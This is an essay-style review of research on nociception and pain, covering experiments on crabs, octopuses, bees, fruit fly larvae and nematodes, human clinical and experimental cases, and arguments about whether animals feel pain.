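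In *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) recorded from the central nervous system of living shore crabs while pressing soft tissues with von Frey filaments or applying acetic acid to them. Both stimuli increased neural activity. Pressure produced a short, strong response, and acid produced a weaker one that lasted longer.

These recordings show that signals about pressure and acid reach the crab's central nervous system. The electrodes picked up the combined activity of many neurons, so the recordings do not show which receptors sent the signals. Crabs also taste and smell with their feelers and legs, so acid could excite chemical receptors unrelated to injury. Recording from single fibres while applying harmless and harmful versions of each stimulus would identify the receptors, as it did in cats and trout.

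### Injured octopuses and squid

Physiologists have known of individual nociceptors in a mollusc, the sea slug *Aplysia*, since the 1980s. These nociceptors do not fire at rest, and because their endings lie in the muscle rather than the skin, they respond to a pinch but not to a light brush. After a deep cut in the tail, nociceptors near the wound had lower thresholds for weeks, while distant ones did not change. This resembles peripheral sensitisation in mammals.

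Robyn Crook studied octopuses with two methods used in rodents, place avoidance and place preference. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021), she let each animal explore a box of three connected chambers with different wall patterns and noted which it preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and confined the octopus to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When it could choose again later, it avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with salt water kept their preference.

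In a second experiment, octopuses injected with acid in an arm received the local anaesthetic lidocaine in one chamber and later preferred that chamber. Lidocaine did not create a preference in octopuses without acid, so the drug was not attractive in itself. The acid-injected octopuses also used their beaks to strip away a small patch of skin at the injection site. Recordings from the nerve bundles between the arms and the brain showed activity that continued for more than half an hour after the acid injection and stopped when Crook numbed the site.

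The results closely match King and colleagues' findings in rats with nerve injuries, but the groups were small, with about eight animals each. Lidocaine also blocks sodium channels in all nearby nerve fibres, and the nerve bundles contain many kinds, so it would have silenced touch and chemical receptors along with any nociceptors. The experiments therefore show that something about the acid was aversive and that numbing the arm relieved it, but not which cells were responsible.

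Crook and colleagues had earlier used squid and predatory fish to test the function of nociception. Fish were more likely to pursue squid with a minor arm injury than uninjured ones, but the injured squid also became more sensitive and began defending themselves sooner. When they blocked nerve activity during the injury with an anaesthetic, this sensitisation did not develop, and more of the injured squid died. The anaesthetic alone did not make uninjured squid more vulnerable. This was the first experiment in any animal to show that sensitisation after an injury improves survival.

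### Bumblebees at hot feeders

A bee that always avoided heat could do so by reflex. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees would tolerate heat for better food. The bees were offered heated and unheated feeders, marked with different colours. The heated feeders were kept at 55°C and always contained a 40% sugar solution, while the unheated ones contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% sugar.

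When the heated and unheated feeders both contained 40% sugar, the bees mostly avoided the heated ones, which confirms that they found the heat aversive. They fed from the heated feeders more often when the sugar in the unheated ones was weaker. The feeders' colours let the bees choose before landing, so sugar could not have changed their choices merely by dulling the heat receptors in their feet. The researchers therefore concluded that the trade-off took place in the brain.

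The experiment cannot show when the bees weighed heat against sugar. A bee might compare the two each time it approaches a feeder, or it might store a single value for each colour, which sugar raises and heat lowers, and fly to the colour with the higher value. Both require the brain to combine nociceptive information with information about food, but only the first involves two motives competing at the moment of choice. The researchers also did not record from the bees' sensory neurons, so the evidence that 55°C activates nociceptors in their feet is indirect.

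### From nociceptor to rolling in the fruit fly larva

Parasitic wasps pierce the skin of fruit fly larvae to lay eggs inside them, and by one estimate they parasitize more than 60% of larvae in the wild. A larva bends into a C shape and rolls sideways like a corkscrew when a wasp attacks it or a hot probe touches it. *Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023) reports that larvae roll after a delay at 38 to 42°C and immediately at 42 to 52°C.

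The larva has only about 10,000 to 15,000 central neurons. Researchers have cut one larva's nervous system into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced neurons and their synapses from slice to slice. They can also switch many types of neuron on with light or silence them genetically, which lets them test whether a connection on the map affects behaviour. The signal for rolling takes the following route:

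1. **C4da neurons** are the nociceptors. Their branches cover the whole body wall. They fire strongly above 38°C and respond to harsh pressure, irritant chemicals and intense blue or ultraviolet light, but not to gentle touch.
2. In the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, C4da neurons excite several types of interneuron, including **Basin**, **DnB**, **A08n** and **mCSI** neurons. Activating any of these types makes larvae roll, and silencing it makes them roll less.
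3. Basin neurons pass the signal on by two paths. One runs through **A00c** neurons up to the brain, and the other through **A05q** neurons within the cord.
4. Both paths lead to **Goro**, a pair of neurons that trigger rolling. Researchers call them command-like because activating them is enough to start the whole movement.

Some connections bypass Goro. DnB neurons also contact the neurons that control motor neurons, and mCSI neurons produce rolling through a motor neuron called SNa, so a larva that loses one type of interneuron may still be able to defend itself.

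Another type, the **Wave** neuron, helps determine the direction of escape. Each segment of the larva has its own Wave neurons, which receive signals from both nociceptors and touch receptors. Activating those near the head makes the larva crawl backwards, and activating those further back makes it crawl forwards. *Useful road maps* (Eschbach and Zlatic, 2020) explains that the neurons receive similar inputs in every segment but connect to different targets.

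Vibration makes the larva more likely to roll, whereas touch weakens the nociceptive signal in Melzack and Wall's gate. Basin neurons receive input from both C4da neurons and vibration-sensitive chordotonal neurons. In one type, Basin-4, the response to both inputs together is greater than the sum of the responses to each alone. Eschbach and Zlatic suggest this is because an attacking predator stimulates several senses at once. Rolling takes a lot of energy, so it makes sense for the larva to require more evidence before it rolls than before it crawls away.

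The circuit can also become less responsive. Larvae that grow up in food containing noxious chemicals later roll less when experimenters activate their C4da neurons. Serotonin-releasing neurons cause this by weakening the signal from the nociceptors to the interneurons.

Much of this evidence comes from using light to activate every neuron of a type at once, whereas a wasp stimulates only a small patch of skin, a limitation Boivin and colleagues acknowledge. The wiring map also comes from a newly hatched larva, while most behavioural tests use older, larger ones. However, researchers who compared part of the nociceptive circuit at both stages found that each neuron received about the same share of its input from each partner, despite a fivefold increase in size. The map is therefore a reasonable guide to the older larvae.

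### A different response to cold

A fruit fly larva exposed to temperatures of 10°C or below contracts, pulling its head and tail towards the middle of its body, rather than rolling. *Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva* (Patel, Cardona and Cox, 2025) traced this response from the sensory neurons to the muscles.

The main cold receptors are C3da neurons, which also respond to gentle touch. The team gave these neurons a fluorescent protein that records calcium activity and cooled the larvae to 6°C. The C3da neurons responded strongly and the C4da neurons weakly. Silencing C3da neurons reduced the contraction, and activating them with light caused it without cold.

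The team then traced which interneurons the C3da neurons contact, and either silenced a type of interneuron or activated it together with the C3da neurons.

| Interneuron | Known role in other behaviour | Silencing it weakened the response to cold | Activating it strengthened contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basins | Rolling | Yes | Yes |
| DnB | Rolling | Yes | Yes |
| mCSI | Rolling | Yes | Yes |
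| A09e | Responses to wind and gentle touch | Yes | Yes |
| Chair-1 | Responses to wind and gentle touch | Yes | No |

Different sensory neurons therefore detect heat and cold, but they connect to many of the same interneurons. Activity in a Basin neuron cannot by itself determine whether the larva rolls or contracts. That probably depends on which other neurons are active at the same time, although the wiring map alone cannot show how the circuit selects between the two movements.

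In 2016 Turner and colleagues reported that the level of C3da activation determined the larva's behaviour, which helps explain how the same neurons can serve both gentle touch and noxious cold. When the team activated the heat and cold neurons together, the larvae mostly contracted, so the cold circuit seems to override the one for rolling.

### The ASH neuron and a rat gene in *C. elegans*

In *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, the best-studied nociceptors are two neurons called ASH, one on each side of the head. Their endings reach the outside through small openings near the mouth. They respond to a touch on the nose, very salty or sugary solutions, acid, heavy metals and bitter substances such as quinine. They excite interneurons that control crawling, and the worm backs away within about a second. Destroying both ASH neurons with a laser largely stops the worm from avoiding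 many of these stimuli.

ASH detects many of them with the help of OSM-9 and OCR-2, two proteins in the same family as TRPV1, the mammalian receptor for heat and capsaicin. Worms normally ignore capsaicin. In *Combinatorial Expression of TRPV Channel Proteins Defines Their Sensory Functions*, Tobin, Madsen and colleagues (2002) inserted the rat TRPV1 gene into worms so that ASH produced the rat protein. These worms backed away from capsaicin.

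The worms did not have to learn to avoid capsaicin, which was probably harmless at the doses used. Capsaicin opened the rat channel, the channel excited ASH, and ASH's existing connections produced the avoidance. Activating ASH is therefore enough to cause avoidance, whatever activates it. An earlier experiment had shown a similar effect with a smell. Worms normally crawl towards diacetyl, which smells of butter, because its receptor is in a neuron that promotes attraction. When Troemel and colleagues put the receptor into a neuron that promotes avoidance instead, the worms crawled away from diacetyl.

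The TRPV1 experiment tested only whether the rat channel can activate the worm neuron. It did not test whether TRPV1 could replace OSM-9 or OCR-2 in detecting salt or touch, so it does not show that the rat and worm proteins are interchangeable. Capsaicin is also an artificial stimulus for the worm, and a neuron that makes large amounts of a foreign channel may respond unusually strongly.

### Inferring heat intensity from a worm's escape

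A worm that backs away faster may have sensed a stronger stimulus. Leung, Mohammadi and colleagues (2016) based a measurement on this idea in *Stereotypical Escape Behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans Allows Quantification of Effective Heat Stimulus Level*. They aimed a brief infrared laser pulse at the heads of crawling worms, varied its power from worm to worm, and tracked each worm's speed and direction. Some worms only paused, while others stopped, reversed and then turned to crawl away. Neurons other than ASH detect most of the laser's heat.

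Among the worms that reversed, stronger pulses mainly made the movement faster without changing its pattern over time. The team could therefore describe an escape with one standard curve, or template, multiplied by a number that depended on the laser:

v(t) = f(I) × u(t) + noise

Here v(t) is the worm's velocity at time t, u(t) is the template, I is the laser's strength, and f(I) is a scale factor that increases with I. The noise covers differences between worms. A separate part of the model gives the probability at each laser strength that a worm only pauses.

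The model predicts behaviour from laser strength. To infer laser strength from behaviour, the team used Bayes' rule:

P(I | v) = P(v | I) × P(I) / P(v)

The probability of a laser strength given the observed movement, P(I | v), is proportional to how likely that strength was to produce the movement, P(v | I), multiplied by how common that strength was in the experiment, P(I). Dividing by P(v) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

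In a simplified, invented example, worms reverse at an average of 100 micrometres per second after a weak pulse and 200 after a strong one, with a standard deviation of 50 in both cases. Half the worms receive each pulse. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a worm that reverses at 180 micrometres per second is about 3.3 times as likely to have received the strong pulse as the weak one. The probability that it received the strong pulse is 3.3 / (3.3 + 1), or about 77%. One worm's speed therefore leaves considerable doubt about which pulse it received, so comparing treatments requires groups of worms. Leung and colleagues used their model to work out which laser strength best revealed a drug's effect and how many worms an experimenter would need to detect it.

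Worms treated with ibuprofen escaped as untreated worms would from a weaker pulse, so the model assigned them a lower effective heat level. In mutant worms with defective TRPV channels, however, the escape did not fit the standard template at any strength, which meant that the mutation had changed more than their sensitivity to heat. Measured only by something simple such as top speed, the mutants could have looked like worms with reduced nociception.

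Ibuprofen may not have changed how the worms sensed heat, although Leung and colleagues describe its effect in terms of "perceived" heat level. Their model represents a weaker stimulus mainly as a slower version of the same escape, so a drug that slightly weakened the worm's muscles could produce a similar result. *C. elegans* also lacks the cyclooxygenase enzymes through which ibuprofen reduces tenderness in mammals, so the drug must act on the worm in some other way. Recording from the heat-sensitive neurons of treated worms would show whether ibuprofen reduces the nociceptive signal or only the movement that follows it.

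## Nociception without pain and pain without nociception in humans

Unlike worms or rats, people can report their pain, so human cases are the most direct test of whether nociception and pain can occur separately. Their reports are imperfect because patients can forget or misdescribe what they felt. Also, in most of the well-known cases, nobody recorded activity from the patient's nociceptors.

### Wounded soldiers and emergency patients

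In 1943 and 1944 the American physician Henry Beecher and his team questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers on the Italian front. According to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*, a third of the men said they felt no pain and another quarter felt only slight pain. Three quarters did not ask for pain relief even when the team offered it. Beecher (1946) writes in *Pain in men wounded in battle* that he took consecutive cases where he could. Each man had one of five kinds of severe wound, such as a compound fracture or a penetrated abdomen. He left out men who were confused or in shock, so neither condition can explain the result.

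Beecher's explanation was that a wound meant something good to a soldier because it got him away from the fighting. If so, civilians with nothing to gain from an injury should feel pain at once. Melzack and Wall, who proposed the gate control theory, examined such people with Tom Ty at an emergency clinic. *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005) reprints the abstract of their 1982 paper. Of 138 alert and rational patients, 51 (37%) said that they had felt no pain at the moment of injury. For most of these patients the pain began within an hour, but for some it took nine hours or more. They were mainly embarrassed at having been careless or worried about losing wages, and none expected to gain anything from the injury. People can therefore have a painless interval after an injury without feeling relief at escaping danger. Such intervals were more common among patients with injuries confined to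 the skin (53%) than among those with deeper injuries (28%).

A later survey, *Pain prevalence and pain relief in trauma patients* (2008), found that 91% of 450 trauma patients were in pain on admission. The two figures are compatible because the survey measured pain on admission, after many painless intervals would have ended.

A broken bone or a deep cut almost certainly excites nociceptors, so cases in which such an injury does not hurt are good evidence that nociceptor firing does not guarantee pain. They do not show how much of the signal reached the brain, because descending inhibition may have weakened it in the spinal cord.

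### Nociceptors that fire without pain

Physiologists can measure nociceptor firing and pain at the same time with microneurography. They push a needle electrode into a nerve of an awake volunteer and record from single fibres while the volunteer rates each stimulus. In 1981 Jan van Hees and Jan Gybels compared the firing of C nociceptors with volunteers' reports. The fibres often fired a few spikes when the volunteer felt no pain. During heating, pain tended to begin when the fibres fired at an average of roughly half a spike per second. Yet firm, painless pressure could make the same kind of fibre fire faster than painful heat did.

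No single firing rate in a C fibre therefore marks the start of pain. Whether pain occurs must depend on how many nociceptors are active, and probably on what the touch fibres are signalling at the same time. Baliki and Apkarian (2015), in *Nociception, pain, negative moods and behavior selection*, report that stimuli too weak to hurt can activate most peripheral nociceptors, though they acknowledge that some human nociceptors can produce pain when activated alone. Even so, microneurography is better evidence than the soldiers' reports, because the experimenter has recorded the nociceptor firing.

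### General anaesthesia and the Surgical Pleth Index

A surgeon's incision excites nociceptors in an anaesthetised patient, and the patient's heart rate and blood pressure often rise. Patients normally remember no pain, but some anaesthetics impair memory, so a patient could feel pain and forget it. Anaesthetists can check for this with the isolated forearm technique. They inflate a cuff around one arm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that hand can still move, and then ask the patient to squeeze. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported that 12 of 260 patients responded shortly after a breathing tube was inserted, and some of them signalled pain. Because the great majority did not respond, general anaesthesia is probably the most common example of nociception without pain, though a lack of memory does not prove it in any one patient.

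Because these patients cannot rate their pain, some anaesthetists use a monitor to judge how strongly the body is reacting to surgery. One such monitor calculates the Surgical Pleth Index (SPI) from a light sensor clipped to the finger. Noxious stimulation activates sympathetic nerves, which narrow the blood vessels in the finger and speed up the heart. The sensor registers a smaller pulse wave and a shorter interval between beats. Software rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 100, using the patient's own earlier values and data from other patients, and combines them:

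SPI = 100 − (0.7 × rescaled pulse amplitude + 0.3 × rescaled heartbeat interval)

If the rescaled amplitude is 60 and the interval is 50 before an incision, the index is 100 − (42 + 15) = 43. If the incision reduces them to 30 and 40, the index rises to 100 − (21 + 12) = 67, and the anaesthetist might give more opioid. Matti Huiku and colleagues, who published the formula in 2007, chose the weights so that the index would rise with the intensity of the surgery and fall with the dose of the opioid remifentanil.

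The index does both, on average. In some trials, anaesthetists who followed it gave less opioid and their patients woke sooner, while other trials found little benefit. But it is not specific to nociception. In 2010 Christoph Ilies and colleagues measured it in patients who were awake during surgery under spinal anaesthesia, which stops nociceptive signals from the operated area reaching the brain. The patients' index was still high, probably because they were anxious, and sedation lowered it. A pacemaker or a drug that speeds up the heart can also raise the index with no change in nociception. In patients awake after an operation, the index distinguishes mild from severe pain only moderately well.

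*Disorders of Consciousness* describes a study in which researchers applied strong electric current to the median nerve (a large nerve in the arm) of 15 behaviourally unresponsive patients. Blood flow increased in the midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex of every patient, so the signal had reached the cortex. It did not increase in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which did respond in healthy people. The scans do not show whether the patients felt anything, and electric current excites touch fibres as well as nociceptors.

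### Phantom limb pain and central pain

Many people who have lost a leg feel pain in the missing foot. *A systematic review of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* correctly gives phantom limb pain as an example of pain without noxious stimulation, since a missing foot cannot be burned or crushed. But the nerves that served the foot still run from the stump to the spinal cord, and cut nociceptors can fire spontaneously. Phantom pain might therefore depend on nociceptor input even though no noxious stimulus causes it.

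Researchers have used local anaesthetic to test whether phantom pain depends on signals from the peripheral nerves, and the results conflict. In 1997 Niels Birbaumer and colleagues numbed the arm nerves near the armpit in six people with phantom pain. The pain disappeared in three and persisted in the other three. In 2014 Marshall Devor's group injected leg amputees with anaesthetic close to the spinal cord, where it could reach the nerve cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia. Phantom pain quickly diminished or vanished in most of the amputees.

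Devor proposes that the cell bodies themselves generate the impulses, so a block further down the nerve would not stop them. This would account for Birbaumer's three unrelieved patients. But anaesthetic injected beside the spine can also spread to the spinal cord's other inputs, and even if the brain produces phantom pain, it might need some ordinary input from the stump to keep doing so. The injections are strong evidence that peripheral input contributes to phantom pain in many amputees, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause.

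A similar dispute concerns central pain, which follows damage to the spinal cord or brain, for example from a stroke. In 2018 Simon Haroutounian and colleagues numbed a nerve in the painful limb of eight people with pain after a stroke, and most of them had complete or substantial relief. The brain damage was evidently not producing the pain on its own. But the study had no placebo injection, and some of the anaesthetic would have entered the blood and could have acted elsewhere.

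Pain after spinal injury is harder to explain by peripheral input. In 1978 Melzack and John Loeser described paraplegic patients who felt pain in their legs even after surgeons had removed a section of the spinal cord, which left nociceptors in the legs with no route through the cord to the brain. Abnormal activity just above the gap may have caused the pain, but it would not have come from the legs.

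Electrical stimulation of the cortex can also cause pain without involving nociceptors. Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations in 164 people who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Only 60 stimulations (1.4%) caused pain, and these were concentrated in the posterior insula and the cortex next to it. Such pain lasts only moments, but here the experimenter knows what triggered it.

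### Asymbolia, cingulotomy and morphine

Some patients reportedly feel pain without minding it. In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, a patient recognises a pinprick as painful but does not pull away and may smile. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in 1928, and in 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients, most of whom had damage involving the insula. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that such patients have the sensory component of pain without the affective one.

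Several of Berthier's patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. The philosopher Colin Klein therefore suggests that asymbolia is a loss of concern for one's own body. On his view, the patient's pain may be much like anyone else's, but the patient no longer has a reason to care about it. The evidence can't settle whether he is right, because it comes from a handful of patients, many of them examined soon after a stroke.

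It is equally uncertain which brain regions must be damaged to remove the unpleasantness of pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient with lesions of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. His reports, facial expressions, cries, withdrawal and involuntary responses such as sweating all indicated normal pain, and at times an excessive reaction to it. Even one such patient casts serious doubt on the idea that unpleasantness requires these regions, although other parts of the brain may have taken over after the damage. The case also weakens the human support for Corder and colleagues' conclusion, based on silencing neurons in mice, that the amygdala is necessary for the unpleasantness of pain.

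Surgeons have sometimes treated intractable pain by destroying part of the anterior cingulate cortex or the fibres beside it, an operation called cingulotomy. In 1962 Eldon Foltz and Lowell White reported that patients often said afterwards the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. Their patients were very ill, and the study had no comparison group. Later tests found that cingulotomy also reduces attention and spontaneous activity, so some patients may have complained less about everything.

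How opioids affect the intensity and unpleasantness of pain evidently varies with the drug, the dose or the kind of pain. Patients on morphine often say they still feel pain but it bothers them less, and many textbooks conclude that opioids act mainly on unpleasantness. But in a 1979 study by Richard Gracely and colleagues, the opioid fentanyl reduced the intensity of pain from stimulated teeth and not its unpleasantness.

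Experiments on healthy volunteers are more reliable than any of these clinical reports. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised people whose hands were in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain was either more or less unpleasant. This changed people's ratings of unpleasantness but had little effect on their ratings of intensity. *Do the psychological effects of vagus nerve stimulation partially mediate vagal pain* cites research in which attention mainly altered the intensity of pain and mood mainly altered its unpleasantness. Intensity and unpleasantness can therefore vary separately to some extent. But only the disputed clinical cases suggest that anyone can have a pain that is not unpleasant at all.

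### People born without working NaV1.7

People born with two defective copies of the gene for NaV1.7 feel no pain from cuts, burns or broken bones, although they can feel touch. They injure themselves repeatedly. Researchers disagree about whether their nociceptors fire, so it is unclear whether these people lack nociception as well as pain.

McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, examined three such adults. They recorded from 38 C fibres using microneurography, and none behaved like a nociceptor. The outermost layer of skin in samples from the lower leg contained few or no nerve fibres. Yet mustard oil produced a red flare around the point of contact, as it does in other people. Nerve endings cause this flare by releasing chemicals, so some fibres could still respond to an irritant and carry impulses over a short distance.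 The participants felt no pain from the oil, while ten healthy people all described stinging and burning.

In *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021) propose that nociceptors without NaV1.7 still fire but cannot pass on the signal. They deleted the channel from the sensory neurons of mice. Painful heat made the neurons fire about as much as in normal mice, but the mice were slow to withdraw. In slices of spinal cord, the incoming fibres needed an average current of 891 microamperes to release glutamate, compared with 279 in normal mice.

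The team attributes the failure to the body's own opioids, which suppress transmitter release. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, restored release to roughly normal. Injecting it around the spinal cord reversed 76% of the mice's insensitivity to heat. A form of naloxone that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect.

Naloxone has also changed what some people without NaV1.7 feel. According to *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, one woman detected none of a series of brief laser pulses before she received the drug and 80% of them afterwards. MacDonald and colleagues gave it to two men and found that it strongly increased pain in one and had no effect on the other. The second man had learned as a teenager to avoid injury by noticing a tingling. Above 42°C the tingling grew stronger with the temperature, but he never found it unpleasant.

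These results are hard to reconcile with a complete loss of nociceptors, because naloxone could not have restored a signal that no fibre carried. But the mouse neurons may not reflect what happens in the people in whom McDermott and colleagues found no C nociceptors. Both defects probably contribute, in proportions that vary from person to person. Either way, too little of the signal gets past the spinal cord to cause pain.

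### The "pain matrix" in people who feel no pain

Painful stimuli reliably activate several brain regions, including the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the somatosensory cortices. Many researchers came to call these regions the "pain matrix" and to treat their activity as a sign of pain. *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) tested this interpretation by scanning two people without working NaV1.7 and four others of similar age. Each received 24 one-second jabs on the back of the right hand from a blunt point 0.2 millimetres across.

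The pain-free pair rated the strength of the sensation at 4.6 out of 10, and the comparison group rated it at 4.4. The pair felt no pain, while the comparison group rated its pain at 3.2 on average. Activity in the "pain matrix" did not differ significantly between the groups.

The scans included only six people, so they could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. The neuroscientist Tor Wager also told Scientific American, in *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, that the team had not isolated the activity related to pain in the comparison group, so it had no basis for measuring what the pain-free pair lacked. But Salomons and colleagues' argument does not require the groups to be identical, because both pain-free people activated these regions, which shows that such activity can occur without pain. The activity probably came from touch. *Common brain activations for painful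 and non-painful aversive stimuli* describes earlier work in which the same regions responded to sights, sounds and touches in proportion to how much each stimulus stood out.

Wager's group had already moved from regions to patterns. Its neurologic pain signature, published in 2013, gives each small volume of the brain a positive or negative weight. To score a scan, the researcher multiplies the activity in each volume by its weight and adds up the results:

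score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₙ × aₙ)

Here a is the activity in a volume and w is its weight. Two scans with equal total activity can receive very different scores. The signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%.

McDermott and colleagues applied it to one of their pain-free participants, using capsaicin cream and heat. He rated his pain at zero, while 12 healthy people rated theirs at about 50 out of 100. His score on the measure was also much lower than theirs. A measure of pain and a measure of nociception should both give this result, because he felt no pain and his brain was also receiving much less nociceptive input. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to scan people with normal nociceptive input who feel no pain.

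### Whether skin and pupils respond to heat or to pain

Hotter stimuli usually cause more pain, more sweating and wider pupils, so it is hard to tell whether the body is reacting to the heat or to the pain. *Objective Measurement of Subjective Pain Perception with Autonomic Body Reactions* states the common view that noxious stimuli cause these autonomic responses and pain does not. Mischkowski, Palacios-Barrios and colleagues challenge this view in *Pain or nociception?* (2019), a corrected version of a 2018 paper. They applied heat at various temperatures to healthy volunteers for 8 seconds at a time and asked for a pain rating on every trial. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and pupil size.

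Mischkowski and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which in simplified form fits two equations:

pain = a × temperature + noise

response = (b × pain) + (c × temperature) + noise

The product a × b is the part of temperature's effect that runs through reported pain, and c is the rest. The researchers found that reported pain statistically mediated the effect of heat on both the skin and the pupils. The evidence was stronger on trials that volunteers rated as painful, but only in the 4 seconds after the heat stopped. The researchers conclude that a person's appraisal of pain regulates the body's response.

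Another explanation fits the same results. The temperature of the heating device is only a rough guide to the nociceptive signal that reaches the brain, because skin thickness, sensitisation and spinal inhibition alter the signal on the way. If the signal is unusually weak on one trial at 48°C, both the pain rating and the sweating will be low. The rating will then predict the sweating better than the temperature does, even if pain has no effect on sweating and both depend on the signal.

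In *Reply to Zaman et al*, Mischkowski and Atlas (2019) answer critics of the study by calling the direction of causation a secondary question. They write that their main aim was to find out whether the response is purely reflexive. The data count against a fixed reflex driven by temperature, but they do not show that the feeling of pain makes people sweat.

There is also evidence that the skin's response can change when pain does not. Scheuren (2023), in *Priming of the autonomic nervous system*, adjusted pinpricks and heat for each of 20 women so that she always rated the pain 4 out of 10. In a control session, the skin's responses declined with repetition. After the experimenters sensitised the skin with heat, the responses did not decline, although rated pain was the same. An animal's sweating or pupil size would therefore be a poor substitute for a pain rating.

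### What the cases prove about necessity and sufficiency

Firing in a nociceptor is not sufficient for pain. Microneurography shows this directly for low rates of firing, and the cases of emergency patients make it very likely even for serious injuries. None of the cases shows that the whole chain of nociceptive activity, from nociceptor to cortex, can occur normally without pain. The soldiers' signals may have stopped at the spinal cord, and anaesthetics disrupt the cortex. Anyone who thinks pain is a pattern of brain activity would expect some such pattern to be sufficient for pain.

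Nociceptor firing is not necessary for pain either, because stimulating the posterior insula can cause pain without it. Phantom limb pain is weaker evidence for this, given the results with local anaesthetic. It does show that pain can occur when no noxious stimulus is present, and so without nociception as IASP defines it, which is the encoding of such a stimulus. Cohen and colleagues could reply that stimulating the insula activates part of their broader "nociceptive apparatus", but that would make their claim that pain requires nociception true by definition.

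The people without NaV1.7 show that pain from ordinary injuries requires a working route from the nociceptors to the brain. This is compatible with the insula experiments. Similarly, people need eyes to see a tree but can still see flashes when a surgeon stimulates the visual cortex.

### Baliki and Apkarian's account of unfelt nociception

Baliki and Apkarian argue that nociception without pain is the normal state, although most discussions treat it as an exception seen in battle and surgery. On their account, nociceptors are active throughout the day and keep people from bending a joint too far or sitting too long in one position, usually without causing pain. For example, signals from nociceptors in the skin, muscle and bone make a person fidget in a chair. Pain begins only when this protection has failed or is about to fail.

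Baliki and Apkarian's best evidence for nociception without pain comes from people who lack working nociceptors. People who have lost theirs to leprosy can severely damage their feet by walking a mile, because nothing makes them adjust their steps. Leprosy also destroys touch fibres, which could contribute to the damage, but people born without the sodium channel NaV1.7 have normal touch and still ruin their joints. Baliki and Apkarian's other main example is a ballet dancer who enjoys hours of dancing on the tips of her toes, where her nociceptors must be firing intensely. However, nobody has recorded from those nociceptors, and dancers often report pain.

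If nociceptors are always active, something must determine when their activity becomes painful. Baliki and Apkarian propose a threshold set by circuits linking the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. Expectations, memories and the value of whatever the person is doing would raise or lower it. A wounded soldier would have a high threshold under fire, and his wound might start to hurt as soon as he was safe.

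Baliki and Apkarian support this with the patient H.M., who lost much of the inner temporal lobe on both sides, including the amygdala, in epilepsy surgery. Thirty years later, he reported no pain from even the most intense heat that researchers applied to his arms and chest. He had not injured himself as people without nociceptors do, so Baliki and Apkarian infer that unfelt nociception was still protecting him. But the 1985 paper on these tests described a wider difficulty in reporting internal states, including hunger, so he may have felt more than he reported. It is also doubtful that losing the amygdala explains why he reported no pain, given the patient with damage to the amygdala, insula and cingulate cortex whose pain was intact.

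Baliki and Apkarian acknowledge that acute pain studies rarely find consistent activity in the limbic regions that are supposed to set the threshold, and that almost nobody has studied how unfelt nociception restrains everyday movement. The claim that nociceptors often guide behaviour without pain is therefore much better supported than the proposed circuit. Researchers could test the claim by recording from the nociceptors of people sitting still for an hour, to see whether the nociceptors fire before each shift of position and whether the person feels any discomfort first.

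## What nociceptive evidence can show about pain in animals

Nociceptors can fire in people who feel no pain, so finding nociceptors in a trout or a crab does not show that the animal feels pain. Researchers who attribute pain to animals need a longer argument, which usually starts from what pain does in humans.

### The argument from human pain

Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo set out a general version of the argument in *Science* in 2025. As ScienceBlog's *researchers outline new approach for better understanding animal consciousness* reports, they look for features that go with conscious experience in humans and then search for similar features in animals. For pain, the argument runs as follows:

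1. In humans, pain is the best explanation of some feature, such as nursing a wound for days.
2. An animal has the same feature.
3. Pain is also the best explanation of the feature in the animal.

If all this is true, the animal probably feels pain.

Many things that accompany human pain are not caused by it. A cook's hand starts to move before the burn hurts, so the pain cannot explain the withdrawal. Pain is a much better explanation of why people take painkillers.

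Whether an animal has the same feature as humans depends on how broadly the feature is described. A description as broad as "avoids harm" includes bacteria, while one as narrow as "has a neocortex" (the six-layered sheet that forms most of the outer surface of the human brain) includes only mammals. A useful description has to include animals built differently from humans but exclude simple reflexes.

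The claim that pain best explains the feature in the animal is the hardest to defend, because the animal's nervous system might do the same job without any feeling. This is unlikely in a rat, because its brain has the same main parts as a human's and morphine acts on the same receptors. The argument is weakest for the animals whose feelings are most in doubt, such as the octopus. An octopus brain evolved separately and has a very different layout, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of similar processes.

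### Eight criteria for sentience

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of argument into eight criteria in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. Their review addressed the British government's question of whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Sentience means the capacity for feelings of any kind, but the criteria focus on pain.

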